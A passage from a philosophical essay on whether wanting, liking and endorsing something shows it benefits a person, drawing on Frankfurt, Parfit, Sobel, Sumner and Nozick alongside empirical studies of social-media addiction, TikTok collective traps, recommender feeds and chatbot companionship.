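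Another of Heathwood's examples shows that people can endorse something that doesn't benefit them. You and a friend both long for the last slice of pizza. You pretend to be full, crave the slice all evening and never wish that you had taken it. You endorse what you did, even though it was a sacrifice. Anyone using endorsement to test for benefit therefore has to ask whether something is good for the person, not just whether the person approves of it.

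### Why endorsement should have authority

Suppose a woman loves reading novels, but her parents taught her that novels are frivolous, and she wishes she didn't want to read them. Frankfurt's account favours the wish over the love of reading. But her wish, a second-order desire, is still just a desire, and being about another desire doesn't make it wiser or more truly her own. Something else has to explain why it should take priority. A third-order desire can't, because the same question arises about it, and so on without end.

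*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) mentions a similar objection by Michael Smith, who argues that theories which base reasons on desires can't justify preferring a second-order desire to whichever desire is stronger. Frankfurt's answer to the regress is that a person can commit herself decisively to one desire and then need not look for higher ones. That ends the regress, but the reader could commit herself just as decisively to her parents' opinion. A more convincing answer is that her wish deserves weight if she formed it by thinking carefully with the relevant facts in mind. But then the wish gets its authority from the thought and the facts, and a first-order desire that she had examined as carefully would deserve the same weight.

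Parfit gives another reason not to let second-order desires overrule the rest. If we ignored every desire that a person would prefer not to have, as his drug example might suggest, we would have to conclude that great pain isn't bad for the person in it. Someone in great pain intensely wants to be out of that state, but would also prefer not to have that desire. One possible repair is to ignore only those desires that people would want to lose even if they could always fulfil them. This still excludes the addict's desire for the drug, which the addict wants to lose although an injection is always available. It keeps the desire to be out of pain, because fulfilling that desire ends the pain. Parfit allows that other revisions might work but finds it simpler to appeal to global preferences.

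Using informed desires instead of actual ones needs a justification too. Sobel's paper replies to David Enoch, who compares improving a person's desires to replacing a watch's battery. A new battery helps because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, any reading would be right and there would be no reason to replace the battery. Similarly, Enoch argues, if a person's desires determine what is good for her, there is no reason to correct them first.

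Sobel replies that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, but would love it after a bite. In a careful test of which ice cream people like best, tasters rinse their mouths between flavours. Their reactions still decide the result, and rinsing only ensures that they are reacting to the flavour they are tasting. Sobel's reply seems right, at least for tastes. The dispute also matters less to a test for counterfeit goods than to a theory of value, because both sides can agree that an informed judgement is better evidence than an uninformed one.

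### Whether one mind can compare different lives

An ideal adviser has to know what each option would be like for the person who chose it. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this makes the approach unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a post by the writer Gwern, outlines the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. To rank two lives reliably, the adviser must know what each is like from the inside.
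2. Some of that knowledge comes only from living the life.
3. If the adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, the memories change what the later ones are like.
4. If the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, the adviser may judge the lives differently at different times, with no neutral way to decide which judgement is correct.

For example, someone who remembers twenty years in a big city can't find out what village life is like for a person who has never left the village. If they forgot the city, they could find out, but then they couldn't compare the two lives.

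*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Norlin, 1995) reviews two related objections by the philosopher Connie Rosati. The first concerns motivation. A tactless person's adviser needs empathy to understand how her remarks hurt her friends, but if she has no empathy herself, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her. The second is that the adviser may be impossible. Choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of stubborn insensitivity changes a person's tastes, unlike choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no stable personality on which to base a preference for either.

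Defenders have replied to several of these steps. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* replies to Rosati by treating a person's ideals as part of what motivates her. If so, a tactless woman who would like to be kinder already has a reason to listen to her adviser. Gwern reports Anton Tupa's objection to the first premise. Tupa thinks an adviser can assess a life without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it, and doubts that knowing what something is like amounts to evaluating it. Stephen Campbell accepts a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Gwern also argues that Sobel's argument requires an adviser who never makes mistakes, a standard no moral system could meet.

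Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require full information, not to one that asks what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. I think this reply is enough for most everyday cases. The late-night viewer has spent some nights watching videos and others sleeping, remembers both, and was much the same person after each, so she can compare them without an ideal adviser. Rosati's objections are more serious for choices that change a person, such as whether to spend twenty years alone.

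### Whether people have true preferences underneath their biases

Some economists hope to find what people would endorse by correcting their choices for mistakes, an approach known as preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. The approach starts from evidence that irrelevant details affect what people choose. In one experiment, students choosing between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who first received the mug and could then sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, although both groups could leave with either the mug or money.

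The case for purification has three steps:

1. Choices that vary with irrelevant details result from errors, such as lapses in attention, knowledge, reasoning or self-control.
2. Without those errors, each person would have consistent preferences.
3. Fulfilling those preferences makes people better off by their own standards.

Infante and colleagues reject the first two steps. They imagine an ordinary man called Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but perfect attention, knowledge, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but those facts may not settle which is better for him overall. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front, so his choices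 may vary just as Joe's do.

Infante and colleagues argue that some economists picture an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. These economists offer no psychological account of how this agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent. In the mug experiment, even if we call the difference between the two valuations irrational, we still don't know whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

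Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden also criticize the work of the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who replied that we can sometimes identify a mistaken preference without assuming an inner agent. Suppose a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it and regrets each binge. It seems safe to say that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational. *‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) acknowledges that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach it attacks.

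Hausman's example is persuasive because the woman's knowledge, regret and general aims all support the same conclusion. Infante and colleagues also accept that some mistakes are clear, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. But many people are more like Joe. For example, a viewer may value both relaxation and sleep without having a settled view about how much of one to give up for the other. We shouldn't assume that enough thought would always settle the question, so an endorsement test should sometimes give no verdict.

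### When people adapt to poor options

Even a consistent, informed preference may reflect a lack of choice. Suppose a woman has lived for years in a remote place where she rarely sees anyone and has come to think she doesn't care for company. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive, because people form them by adjusting to the options they have. The fox in the fable does something similar when he can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

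This is a problem for any test that relies on a person's own values. Information can correct the woman's beliefs about friendship, but her isolation may also have changed what she cares about. If so, she could know all the facts and still endorse her solitude. She might also endorse a poor substitute for friendship, because she no longer wants what it lacks.

Railton's account has a partial answer. The adviser knows which new tastes a person could acquire, and might see that the woman would come to love company if she had more of it. Parfit's treatment of *King Lear* suggests comparing how glad she is of her present life with how glad she would be of a more sociable one. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* similarly argues that what counts is how people feel about a life while they are leading it, not how they would have felt about it from a different life. But if she would be equally glad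 of both lives, this comparison can't show that she is missing anything.

Heathwood (2005), in *The problem of defective desires*, defends counting people's actual desires, including poorly cultivated and artificially aroused ones. He argues that each supposedly defective kind of desire is either not defective or defective in a way that the theory can explain. For example, the woman might gain something from the solitude she wants, but wanting it might keep her from fulfilling more and stronger desires. She might then be better off with different desires, even though she benefits from fulfilling the ones she has.

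Adapting isn't always a mistake. A pianist who injures a hand may take up teaching and come to love it for good reasons. One way to tell whether it is a mistake is to restore the missing option. If the isolated woman spends several months among friendly people and still prefers to live alone, her preference probably doesn't depend on having had no choice. If she changes her mind, her earlier endorsement was weak evidence that solitude was good for her.

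### A practical definition

For practical purposes, a person endorses an activity if she judges that its present place in her life is good for her, compared with the realistic alternatives. She must know the facts that could change her mind, have thought long enough for her answer to settle, and not be driven by a craving or a recent disappointment when she judges.

A person reflecting on a preference needs much less information than Railton's adviser has. They need to know what the activity really is, how much time it takes, how it tends to affect them later, and what else they could do. The woman with the false friend needs to know that he mocks her, but not the laws of physics. Where a description of the alternative isn't enough, the person needs some experience of it, just as someone has to taste pineapple to know whether they like it.

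No theory specifies how long a person should reflect. A reasonable minimum is to ask the person twice, at least a week apart, and to vary the wording. The viewer could first say whether she would give up her late-night videos for an extra hour of sleep, and later whether she would give up an hour of sleep for the videos. If her answers conflict, she has no settled view. Infante and colleagues describe a similar rule from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who count a preference only if it stays the same when irrelevant conditions change, and accept that some cases will remain ambiguous.

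The time of day can also matter. Infante and colleagues describe a study in which workers chose a snack to receive a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy one in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than after lunch. The study doesn't show which choice was right, so counting only the answers people give when they are full would be arbitrary. Asking at both times and looking for agreement is safer. For the same reason, the viewer should judge her month of videos once in the evening and once in the morning. She should also do so while she can still change her habits.

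Some activities change people so much that their judgements before and after differ. Parfit's drug is an easy case because the person rejects the addiction both before and after it begins. If someone dreads moving to the country but loves it once she is there, neither judgement is automatically correct. Her later judgement draws on experience, but she may have adapted to having no way back. Both judgements should be recorded, along with how strongly she holds each.

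Railton warns that asking people to reflect can itself change their preferences, just as a measurement can disturb the thing it measures. If someone tells the woman what her friend says behind her back, she will have the fact she needed but will also be hurt. She may say that night that the whole friendship was worthless, and a week later that she would still like to see him now and then, though not to confide in him.

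## Measured gaps between what people choose and what they endorse

Few experiments give people all the facts and time that endorsement requires. Researchers can more easily compare a person's everyday choices with a second answer from her, such as a limit she sets on her own use, a price she puts on everyone giving up a product, or a rating of what she would ideally read. The two can differ for several reasons, some of which have nothing to do with whether the product is hollow.

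### Paying for limits on oneself

Suppose the late-night viewer decides at noon to stop watching at midnight, but at midnight she keeps watching. Nobody can tell from these two choices alone which one she endorses. But if she would pay at noon for a phone that locks at midnight, she was probably serious about stopping.

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in spring 2020, who installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day.

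Researchers randomly gave 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps. Changes took effect the next day, so nobody could raise a limit in the middle of a session. When they reached a limit, some people could override it immediately, others had to wait up to twenty minutes, and a fifth couldn't override it at all.

The surveys encouraged people to set limits that matched their ideal use, but offered no reward for doing so. Even so, 78% of those with the tool had limits strict enough to matter in the last weeks of the study. Access to the tool reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, though people spent about 12 of those minutes on other apps on the same phone. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

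A second treatment offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six apps. During the three weeks of the offer, they cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than other participants in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the next three weeks. This suggests that using the apps is partly a habit, which weakens when people cut back.

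Economists call a product addictive if using it now increases later use and people use it more than they would have chosen in advance, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song explain in *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief based on the experiment. The word has other meanings in neuroscience, where it can refer to sensitized wanting, and in law. In Kaley's case, K.G.M. v. Meta, the jury found in March 2026 that Meta and Google had been negligent in designing their platforms.

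### How the model reaches 31%

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the time people spend on the six apps, which is about twice the reduction they measured. The difference comes from an economic model of habits.

In the model, a person thinking ahead values *x* hours of use at u(x, s), where *s* is a stock of past use that makes present use more attractive. When the moment comes, she chooses as if the value were

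u(x, s) + γx

where γ is the strength of temptation in dollars per hour. After each three-week period the stock becomes ρ(s + x), with ρ less than 1, so older use gradually loses its influence. The estimate then takes four steps:

1. **Response to price.** A payment of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes, or 0.93 hours, a day. At that rate, it would take $2.50 / 0.93, or about $2.68 an hour, to reduce use by one hour a day.
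2. **Temptation.** In the first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes, or 0.405 hours, a day. If they removed all temptation, then γ = 2.68 × 0.405, or about $1.09 an hour. A tax of that size would bring use down to what people would have chosen in advance.
3. **Habit.** The way the bonus effect faded implies that an extra minute of daily use in one period directly adds 0.34 minutes in the next, 0.10 in the one after, and about 0.49 in total. The added minutes strengthen the habit too, so lasting overuse grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.49), or about 1.96.
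4. **Long-run effect.** Temptation therefore adds 24.3 × 1.96, or about 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of 153.

About half of the 31% thus comes from people's measured response to limits and the other half from the habit calculation. The experiment doesn't support the habit calculation very well. If the model were right, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded.

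The estimate may also be too low, because the researchers assumed that the limits removed all temptation even though many people overrode them. Their other methods gave estimates of γ between about $1 and $3 an hour. The 16% figure is still closer to a direct measurement than the 31% figure, which depends on the model.

The effect also varies widely around the average. According to Allcott and colleagues, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Measuring demand for limits can also miss people who don't expect to need them. Participants with neither the limits nor the bonus underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even after the researchers told them how much they had recently used the apps.

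By the participants' own valuations, the overuse costs them little. In the model, the cost rises from almost nothing for the first minute beyond what a person would have chosen to a rate of $1.09 an hour for the last. The average rate is half of that, so 0.405 hours of overuse a day costs about $0.22 (½ × 1.09 × 0.405). This leaves out any long-term effects of the habit on well-being, which the experiment couldn't measure.

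People may also want to limit things that are good for them. Someone who stays up too late reading novels might pay for a lamp that switches itself off, but that wouldn't make the novels hollow. Demand for limits is better evidence that people overuse something than that it is hollow. It is more informative when people want to limit some activities but not others. In the baseline survey, the average participant wanted to use Facebook 22% less, didn't want to change her use of email, news or maps, and wanted to spend slightly more time on phone calls, music and podcasts.

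Allcott and colleagues apply the same idea to app features. Some features make people want to allow themselves more time in future, while others make them want to restrict it. Both kinds increase time spent, but only the second is addictive in the economists' sense. A company could find out which kind autoplay is by asking users in the morning whether they want it on that night.

### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

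A person can also dislike a product and have good reason to keep using it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied this possibility in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), through experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. The main analysis included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

The researchers first asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. To encourage honest answers, they told students that a computer would draw an offer, and that a selected student would receive it only if she had been willing to accept less. The average price was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. By the usual economic reasoning, the apps are worth that much to their users.

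The researchers then described a larger study in which all participating students at the same university would be asked to deactivate their accounts. The average payment students required to join them fell to $39 for TikTok and $37 for Instagram. Finally, students said whether they preferred to keep all these accounts active, including their own, or shut them all down. On average, TikTok users would pay $24 for the shutdown and Instagram users would pay $6. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something.

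If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, using TikTok while others use it is worth −$24 to a student. Being the only one to leave is $55 worse, at −$79. If the others left, a student would still want $39 to give TikTok up, so being one of the few remaining users is worth $39.

| | Others use TikTok | Others leave |
|---|---|---|
| **She uses TikTok** | −$24 | $39 |
| **She leaves** | −$79 | $0 |

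The table simplifies the results by combining averages across students and treating the campus as a student's whole social world, but it shows why the gap need not involve weak will. The students face a prisoner's dilemma. Each student is better off using TikTok whatever the others do, so they all use it and end up at −$24, although they would all prefer the zero they would get by leaving together.

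A student with perfect self-control who thought about it for a week would still keep her account. A time limit that locked her out would leave her $55 worse off. She needs an agreement that binds the other students too, and a single day when everybody deletes the app may not be enough, because each student would gain $39 by coming back once the others had left.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) explains how a group can get into this position. The first people to join a platform usually like it. As more join, staying away means missing more, until even people who wish the platform didn't exist are better off using it. By then its popularity is poor evidence that users benefit from its existence.

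Weak will may still explain some of the use. The researchers asked users who preferred a world without the app why they kept using it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, mentioned by 40% of these TikTok users and 76% of these Instagram users. But 33% of the TikTok group mentioned addiction or poor self-control, compared with 11% of the Instagram group.

The result complicates the endorsement test, which compares an activity with the realistic alternatives. The student endorses her use of TikTok when the alternative is quitting by herself, but rejects it when the alternative is everyone quitting together. Both answers are sincere and well informed, so anyone who applies the test has to specify the alternative.

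Neither answer shows that TikTok has no real value. Music students competing for a few orchestra places might all prefer that everyone practised an hour less, but each hour would still build real skill. In a survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, 44% of people who owned a luxury brand said they would prefer a world without it, which suggests a similar trap.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to join a deactivation study. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed, so the volunteers probably liked the app less than other students did. The campus shutdown required two-thirds of a university's students to sign up, and it never took place. Participants in the Instagram experiment put the chance of enough people signing up at about 45%, so they didn't treat the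 shutdown as purely imaginary, but each had little chance of being the one whose choice counted.

The answers also varied with the question. Although 60% of TikTok users would pay for the four-week shutdown, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. Among Instagram users, 46% would pay for the shutdown and 57% would prefer a world without Instagram. Some TikTok users may have wanted everyone to take a break from the app but not wanted it gone for good.

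A general dislike of technology can't explain the whole result. When the researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps, students put a lower value on everyone having them than on having them individually, but that value was still clearly positive. Among these volunteers, the evidence for a trap is fairly strong for TikTok and weaker for Instagram, since the median Instagram user would have had to be paid about $10 to accept the shutdown.

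### Asking people what they would ideally see

Limits and shutdowns apply to whole apps, but a feed can contain both good and hollow items. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked 898 people how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read news articles from social media. They used the answers to train two models, one to predict each kind of preference.

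In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts and then received a recommendation for one of ten other articles. Depending on their group, they got the article the first model predicted they would actually want most, the article the second model predicted they would ideally want most, or a random one. The first model was more likely to pick a story about a paternity scandal, and the second was more likely to pick tips on personal finance.

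Everyone had to read the recommended article, so the ratings include those of people who would have preferred a random one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed. Ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| | Article for actual preferences | Article for ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyment | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
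| Felt time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People chose the first set of articles more often and enjoyed them more, so those articles would have passed the liking test. But people thought the other articles did them more good.

But these ratings don't show that they were right. Someone who thinks she ought to read about personal finance may choose it as her ideal and then, for the same reason, say it made her better off. The researchers didn't test what readers learned or whether they acted on the advice. They also measured reactions to only one article, so people who said they would use the service again might have tired of such articles within a week.

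Milli and colleagues asked similar questions about tweets from people's own timelines. For each of 806 users, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm ranked highest and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Users rated the tweets in a random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Users didn't prefer the algorithm's political tweets.

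The researchers then built a third timeline from the tweets that each user said they valued most. It was less angry, partisan and hostile, but may have contained more tweets that agreed with the user's views. A user who also wants an accurate picture of politics might approve of every tweet and still not endorse the one-sided feed they form, much as Parfit's addict can want each injection but not the addiction.

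In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 to design a whole feed. In an earlier survey, participants had one minute to react to eight posts. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they would want in an ideal feed. They reacted about equally often to posts from poor and good sources, but gave significantly more coins to posts from good sources.

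In the interviews, each participant arranged posts for an imagined user and compared the result with a feed that ranked the same posts by their engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds put reliable sources nearer the top and had a similar mix of political views. This suggests that people may choose more variety when they judge a whole feed than when they rate one tweet at a time.

Kim and colleagues' study was small and excluded four people who showed no gap between their reactions and their coins, so we can't tell from it how common the gap is. Participants were also choosing for somebody else while explaining themselves to a researcher, and people may recommend a more balanced feed than they would want for themselves.

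### When people misjudge their own preferences

All these studies rely on what people say when they stop to think. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about this. Fifty people who regularly handle email at work saw pairs of imaginary emails and chose which one they would rather have an AI system help them answer. The emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to reply, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine.

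After 15 choices each, participants ranked these four features by how much they mattered. They ranked urgency first (average rank 2.06) and effort second (2.18). In their choices, though, effort mattered most and urgency had almost no overall effect. A rule that weighted the features by people's rankings predicted 57.7% of the 750 choices. A rule that weighted all four equally predicted 58.9%, and one based on the choices themselves predicted 61.3%.

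Lai and colleagues conclude that designers should learn from behaviour rather than ask users what they want. This goes further than the results allow. The behavioural rule predicted 61.3% of choices and the stated rankings predicted 57.7%, a difference of 27 choices out of 750. Urgency and effort were ranked nearly equally at the top, but the researchers gave urgency a weight of 40% and effort 30%. They also took the behavioural rule's weights from the same choices it had to predict, which gave it an advantage. That advantage doesn't explain the whole difference, because a separate model tested on choices it had not seen still did better than the stated rankings, at 60.5%.

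Just after choosing, people mentioned urgency in about 20% of their explanations, but at the end of the study they mentioned it in 66% of their general reflections. The researchers suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that it sounds more professional to want help with a deadline than to want to avoid hard work. If so, people partly made up a respectable explanation afterwards.

But these participants were wrong about why they made their choices, which is different from being wrong about what they wanted. The late-night viewer may say she watches videos to relax when she watches out of boredom, but that mistake casts little doubt on her claim that she would rather be asleep. The emails were also imaginary, so the study compared two kinds of survey answers, not what people said with what they did at work.

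The finding is a bigger problem for methods that ask people to state general principles, such as how much a feed should value accuracy or variety. People may weigh accuracy and variety no better than they weigh urgency and effort. Asking about particular articles, as Khambatta and colleagues did, avoids the problem, although people may still give the answer that sounds best.

### When to trust the answer over the choice

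A stated answer deserves more trust than a choice when something other than the person's considered view explains the choice. A strong pull towards the phone may explain why the viewer keeps watching at midnight, while the student uses TikTok because everyone else does. Either explanation needs independent evidence, such as the viewer's willingness to pay for a lock or the student's willingness to pay for a shutdown. Without such evidence, an observer could dismiss any choice they dislike by saying "she didn't really want it".

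The choice deserves more trust when the person makes it calmly, repeatedly and with good information, especially if one answer about what she endorses would make her look better. Suppose someone says she would ideally watch documentaries but never picks one, even on a free afternoon when she isn't tired. A feed full of documentaries would probably bore her.

Experience of both options also matters, and most of the students had probably never spent a month on a campus without TikTok. Asking the same questions before and after an actual shutdown would be more informative than a larger survey.

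When a person's answers and choices conflict, letting her choose in advance can help show which to believe. At noon, the viewer could pick what her feed will show that night, knowing she can't change it until the next day. If she picks documentaries every day for a month and is still glad of them afterwards, her stated ideal was sincere, even if she would have clicked on something else at midnight. If she picks the funny videos even at noon, when she isn't tempted, she probably likes them more than she admits.

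## Hollow goods that are wanted, liked and endorsed

A false friend can be a pleasure to see, give no cause for regret and win a person's sincere approval. The liking, regret and endorsement tests all consult the person's own attitudes, so a good enough counterfeit may pass every one. For friendship, the objection goes like this:

1. The three tests consult only a person's attitudes to a relationship.
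2. Friendship also requires something beyond her attitudes, because the other party has to care about her for her own sake.
3. A person can want, like and endorse a relationship in which nobody cares about her, and never regret it.
4. Such a relationship passes all three tests but isn't a friendship.
5. Being cared about is part of what makes friendship worth having.
6. The tests can therefore pass a counterfeit friendship.

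A similar argument applies to knowledge, where truth plays the role that care played above. A viewer may enjoy a video, never regret it and approve of having watched it, even though its main claim is false.

A person may approve of a relationship in which the other party doesn't care about her because she wrongly believes that they do. The endorsement test fails here only in practice, because it requires her to know any fact that could change her mind, and whoever asks her may not know those facts either. Another person may know that the other party doesn't care and be content anyway. More information won't change her answer, so her case threatens the test even in principle.

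### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick devised the best-known example in the 1970s. In his 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes, a machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. You would stay in it for life and forget that you had plugged in. Friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines to everybody, so you needn't stay out to help others. A person inside would enjoy her love affair, have no reason to regret it and approve of it whenever she thought about it, even though nobody loved her.

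Dan Weijers found that 84% of participants said they would turn down Nozick's original experience machine, which offered two years of experiences at a time. Many philosophers thought that such reactions refuted hedonism. They reasoned that people care about being in touch with reality for its own sake, and that the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for them.

About 34% of those who refused had rejected some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Excluding them removes about 29 of every 100 participants but doesn't change the result much. Of the remaining 71, 55 (78%) refused, even assuming that the other 16 would all have plugged in.

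Whether someone has already lived in a machine seems to matter more. When Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine they were already in one, only 13% chose to leave. His sample was small, and people's answers must depend partly on what they expect to find outside. Weijers then asked about a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine, and 55% of participants chose the machine for her. People may refuse Nozick's offer largely because they prefer the life they already have.

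That weakens the case against hedonism, but it also creates a problem for the endorsement test. If someone would endorse real life while outside the machine and the machine while inside it, her answer mostly reflects where she is when asked. A person who has talked to the same chatbot every night for three years may likewise endorse it because she is used to it.

### Two lives that feel the same

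Shelly Kagan's example of a deceived businessman avoids this problem, because nobody has to move from one life to another. *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen 2008) discusses a version in which the businessman believes at the end of his life that his family loves him and his community respects him. In fact his wife cheated on him, his children were nice to him so they could borrow the car, and his neighbours wanted his donations. Another man has exactly the same experiences, but his family and neighbours are sincere. Most people think the second life is better.

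Hedonists have to disagree. As Crisp explains in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, they think pleasure is good only because it is pleasant, so it makes no difference whether it rests on a deception. On this view, the two men's lives were equally good for them. More than 90% of people in one survey seemed to reject this view, saying that a stranger should choose a life in touch with reality over an equally pleasant one without it. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the survey didn't let anyone answer that the two lives were equally good.

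Hedonists can also explain why the deceived life seems worse. Petersen, drawing on Fred Feldman, suggests that people struggle to imagine a deception that never comes out, so they picture the misery of discovering it. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think that moral judgements interfere, because a life in touch with reality does more for the world. Their explanation works better for the experience machine than for a false friend. The woman with the mocking friend still listens to his troubles and buys him dinner, so she does as much for others as she would if he were sincere. People's anger at him could still affect how they judge her life.

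Hedonists have a harder time explaining how people react when they find out. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, observes that people tend to be hurt and angry when they learn that others faked their feelings for them. If only appearances had mattered to them, they would have nothing to be angry about except the discovery itself. A hedonist can count the pain of finding out as a harm, but the woman is upset about the years before she knew.

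Objective-list theorists can say that she lacked a real friend in those years, and many desire theorists can say that she wanted a sincere one. Parfit contrasts such desire theories with what he calls Preference-Hedonism, which counts only preferences about features of life that a person can detect by looking inward. On that theory, her false belief does not make her worse off, because it makes no difference to her state of mind.

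Desire theorists have more trouble with people who know the facts and don't mind. Some people want to plug into the experience machine, and a simple desire theory implies that they would be better off inside. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions the usual assumption that Nozick's example is a problem only for hedonists. But desire theorists have a good reply in Heathwood's view that getting something benefits us only if we want it or have some other positive attitude towards it, or if it leads to something else that we want or feel positively about. If a woman has no interest in being loved and feels nothing when she is, it is odd to insist that the love does her good.

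### Happiness that is informed and autonomous

The Canadian philosopher Wayne Sumner looks for a position between these views. In a 1996 book, he identifies well-being with authentic happiness. A person has to be satisfied with her life as she experiences it, but her satisfaction counts only if it meets two further conditions:

- **Information.** It doesn't depend on false beliefs about parts of her life that clearly matter to her. She has enough information when learning more would not change how she evaluates her life.
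- **Autonomy.** It doesn't result from indoctrination, exploitation or similar pressures on her values. Sumner has in mind people such as a hopeless beggar or a dominated housewife, who may have learned to expect very little.

Suppose the deceived businessman learns the truth. He may decide that his life was a farce, or that he was cheated but had a great life anyway. His earlier happiness was well-being only in the second case. Sumner thinks neither reaction is the correct one and the decision is up to the businessman.

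By this standard, the woman's friendship with the false friend is counterfeit if she would reject it once she knew about the mockery. A chatbot's company isn't counterfeit for a contented user who knows what the chatbot is, as long as her contentment is autonomous. That condition may be hard to meet. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that companies profit from deepening lonely users' attachment, and that people turn to these products partly because public services and community life have declined. A user with no other company may have lowered her standards, much as Sumner's beggar has. But loneliness doesn't always distort people's values, and some lonely users may know what they would prefer and accept the chatbot as second best.

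Petersen raises several objections to the information condition. In one example, a man points a gun at you, counts to ten, and walks away. You never learn that the gun was a toy. Your terror depended on a false belief, so it seems Sumner can't count it as bad for you until you know the facts. Sumner could answer by asking what you would say if you knew, since most people would still call those ten seconds awful. Petersen also objects that, under this condition, nobody could be sure how well their life is going. That is true, but it seems reasonable to accept if other people can deceive us about what matters most.

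More seriously, informed judgements can change. The businessman might judge his earlier life worthless when he is fifty and good when he is seventy, even though he knows the same facts both times. Petersen notes that Sumner doesn't say which judgement has authority. *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* describes a related problem for all theories based on attitudes, which have to separate flawed attitudes from sound ones while still treating the person as the final authority. The more attitudes a theory excludes, the less it depends on the person's own point of view.

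Petersen's last example suggests that the information condition is too strict. You can visit only one of two dying acquaintances. The first would be delighted, but only because he wrongly believes you like him. The second knows you are coming to ease your conscience and would enjoy the visit a little. If deceived happiness counts for nothing, only the second man's small pleasure matters. Sumner mentions the possibility that deceived happiness counts, but for less than informed happiness. That seems more plausible and fits the idea that a counterfeit friendship can still give real pleasure.

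### Whether a chatbot can be a friend

Most philosophers who deny that chatbots can be friends start from the claim that friendship requires care. Helton (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, proposes that two individuals can be friends only if each cares about the other for the other's sake, and that care disposes each to look after the other. On Helton's view, a language model may comfort a user, but it doesn't care about her because it has no consciousness, emotions or deep values. The 2025 paper *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* explains that comfort isn't enough because people also help each other in paid relationships, whereas care involves concern for the other person's well-being for its own sake.

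The user can't be a friend to the chatbot either. This is the main argument of Lott and Hasselberger's *With Friends Like These* (2025), which they illustrate with a car and a camel. Clean oil is good for a car and eating cacti is good for a camel. But what is good for a car depends on what people want cars for, while a camel's heart and lungs serve the camel's own life. People can therefore look after a camel for its own sake, but not a car. Lott and Hasselberger think existing chatbots are like cars in this respect.

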